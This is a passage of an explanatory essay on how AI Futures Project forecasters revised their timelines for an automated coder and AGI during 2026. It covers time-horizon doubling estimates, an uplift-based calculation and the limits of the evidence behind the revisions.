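In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two, as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which seemed to support the later dates.

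By April the team had moved its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The starting dates differ slightly from December's because both forecasters had made small revisions in January.) New AI models had stayed on the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon required for an automated coder from 3 years to 1.

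In August the team added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The AI Futures Project prefers the uplift method, and a simple version of it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026 and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

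One can also easily build a downside case from these numbers. If doublings take 10 months, the date moves to early 2030. The calculation also gives 2030 if doublings take 5 months but uplift was only 1.04 in August, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also use the same projections for compute and staff, so an error in those would affect all of them.

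Each author now adjusted the model's output differently. Kokotajlo dropped the one-year delay and put the arrival of an automated coder a month earlier than the model did. Lifland kept a delay, for the same reasons as in December. Brendan Halstead, a co-author publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This raised the probability of an arrival after January 2030 by a third and nearly doubled the probability of one after January 2035.

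Three months of new data led both authors to move their medians about a year and a half earlier in April, at least as much as they had added by judgment in December. The revisions count against Kokotajlo's expectation of an early slowdown and suggest that neither author's median was precise enough for a one-year adjustment to mean much. Lifland's median for AGI had already moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then later, to 2035, by January 2026.

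But the revisions provide little evidence about the late tail. They came from faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement for an automated coder, and a quarter of fast progress in AI coding has little bearing on whether some obstacle could delay progress until 2085. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so readers who want to include wars, bans or a deliberate pause now have to add them separately.

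The revisions also didn't test the forecast of slower compute growth. In August the compute and staff projections still dated from December 2025, and Halstead had become more optimistic about AI investment since then. SemiAnalysis cut its chip forecasts in November, and the AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines by late that month. If the project lowers its compute projections to match, Kokotajlo's median will probably move little, because much of the lost capacity was due in 2028 or later, but the late percentiles could move by years.
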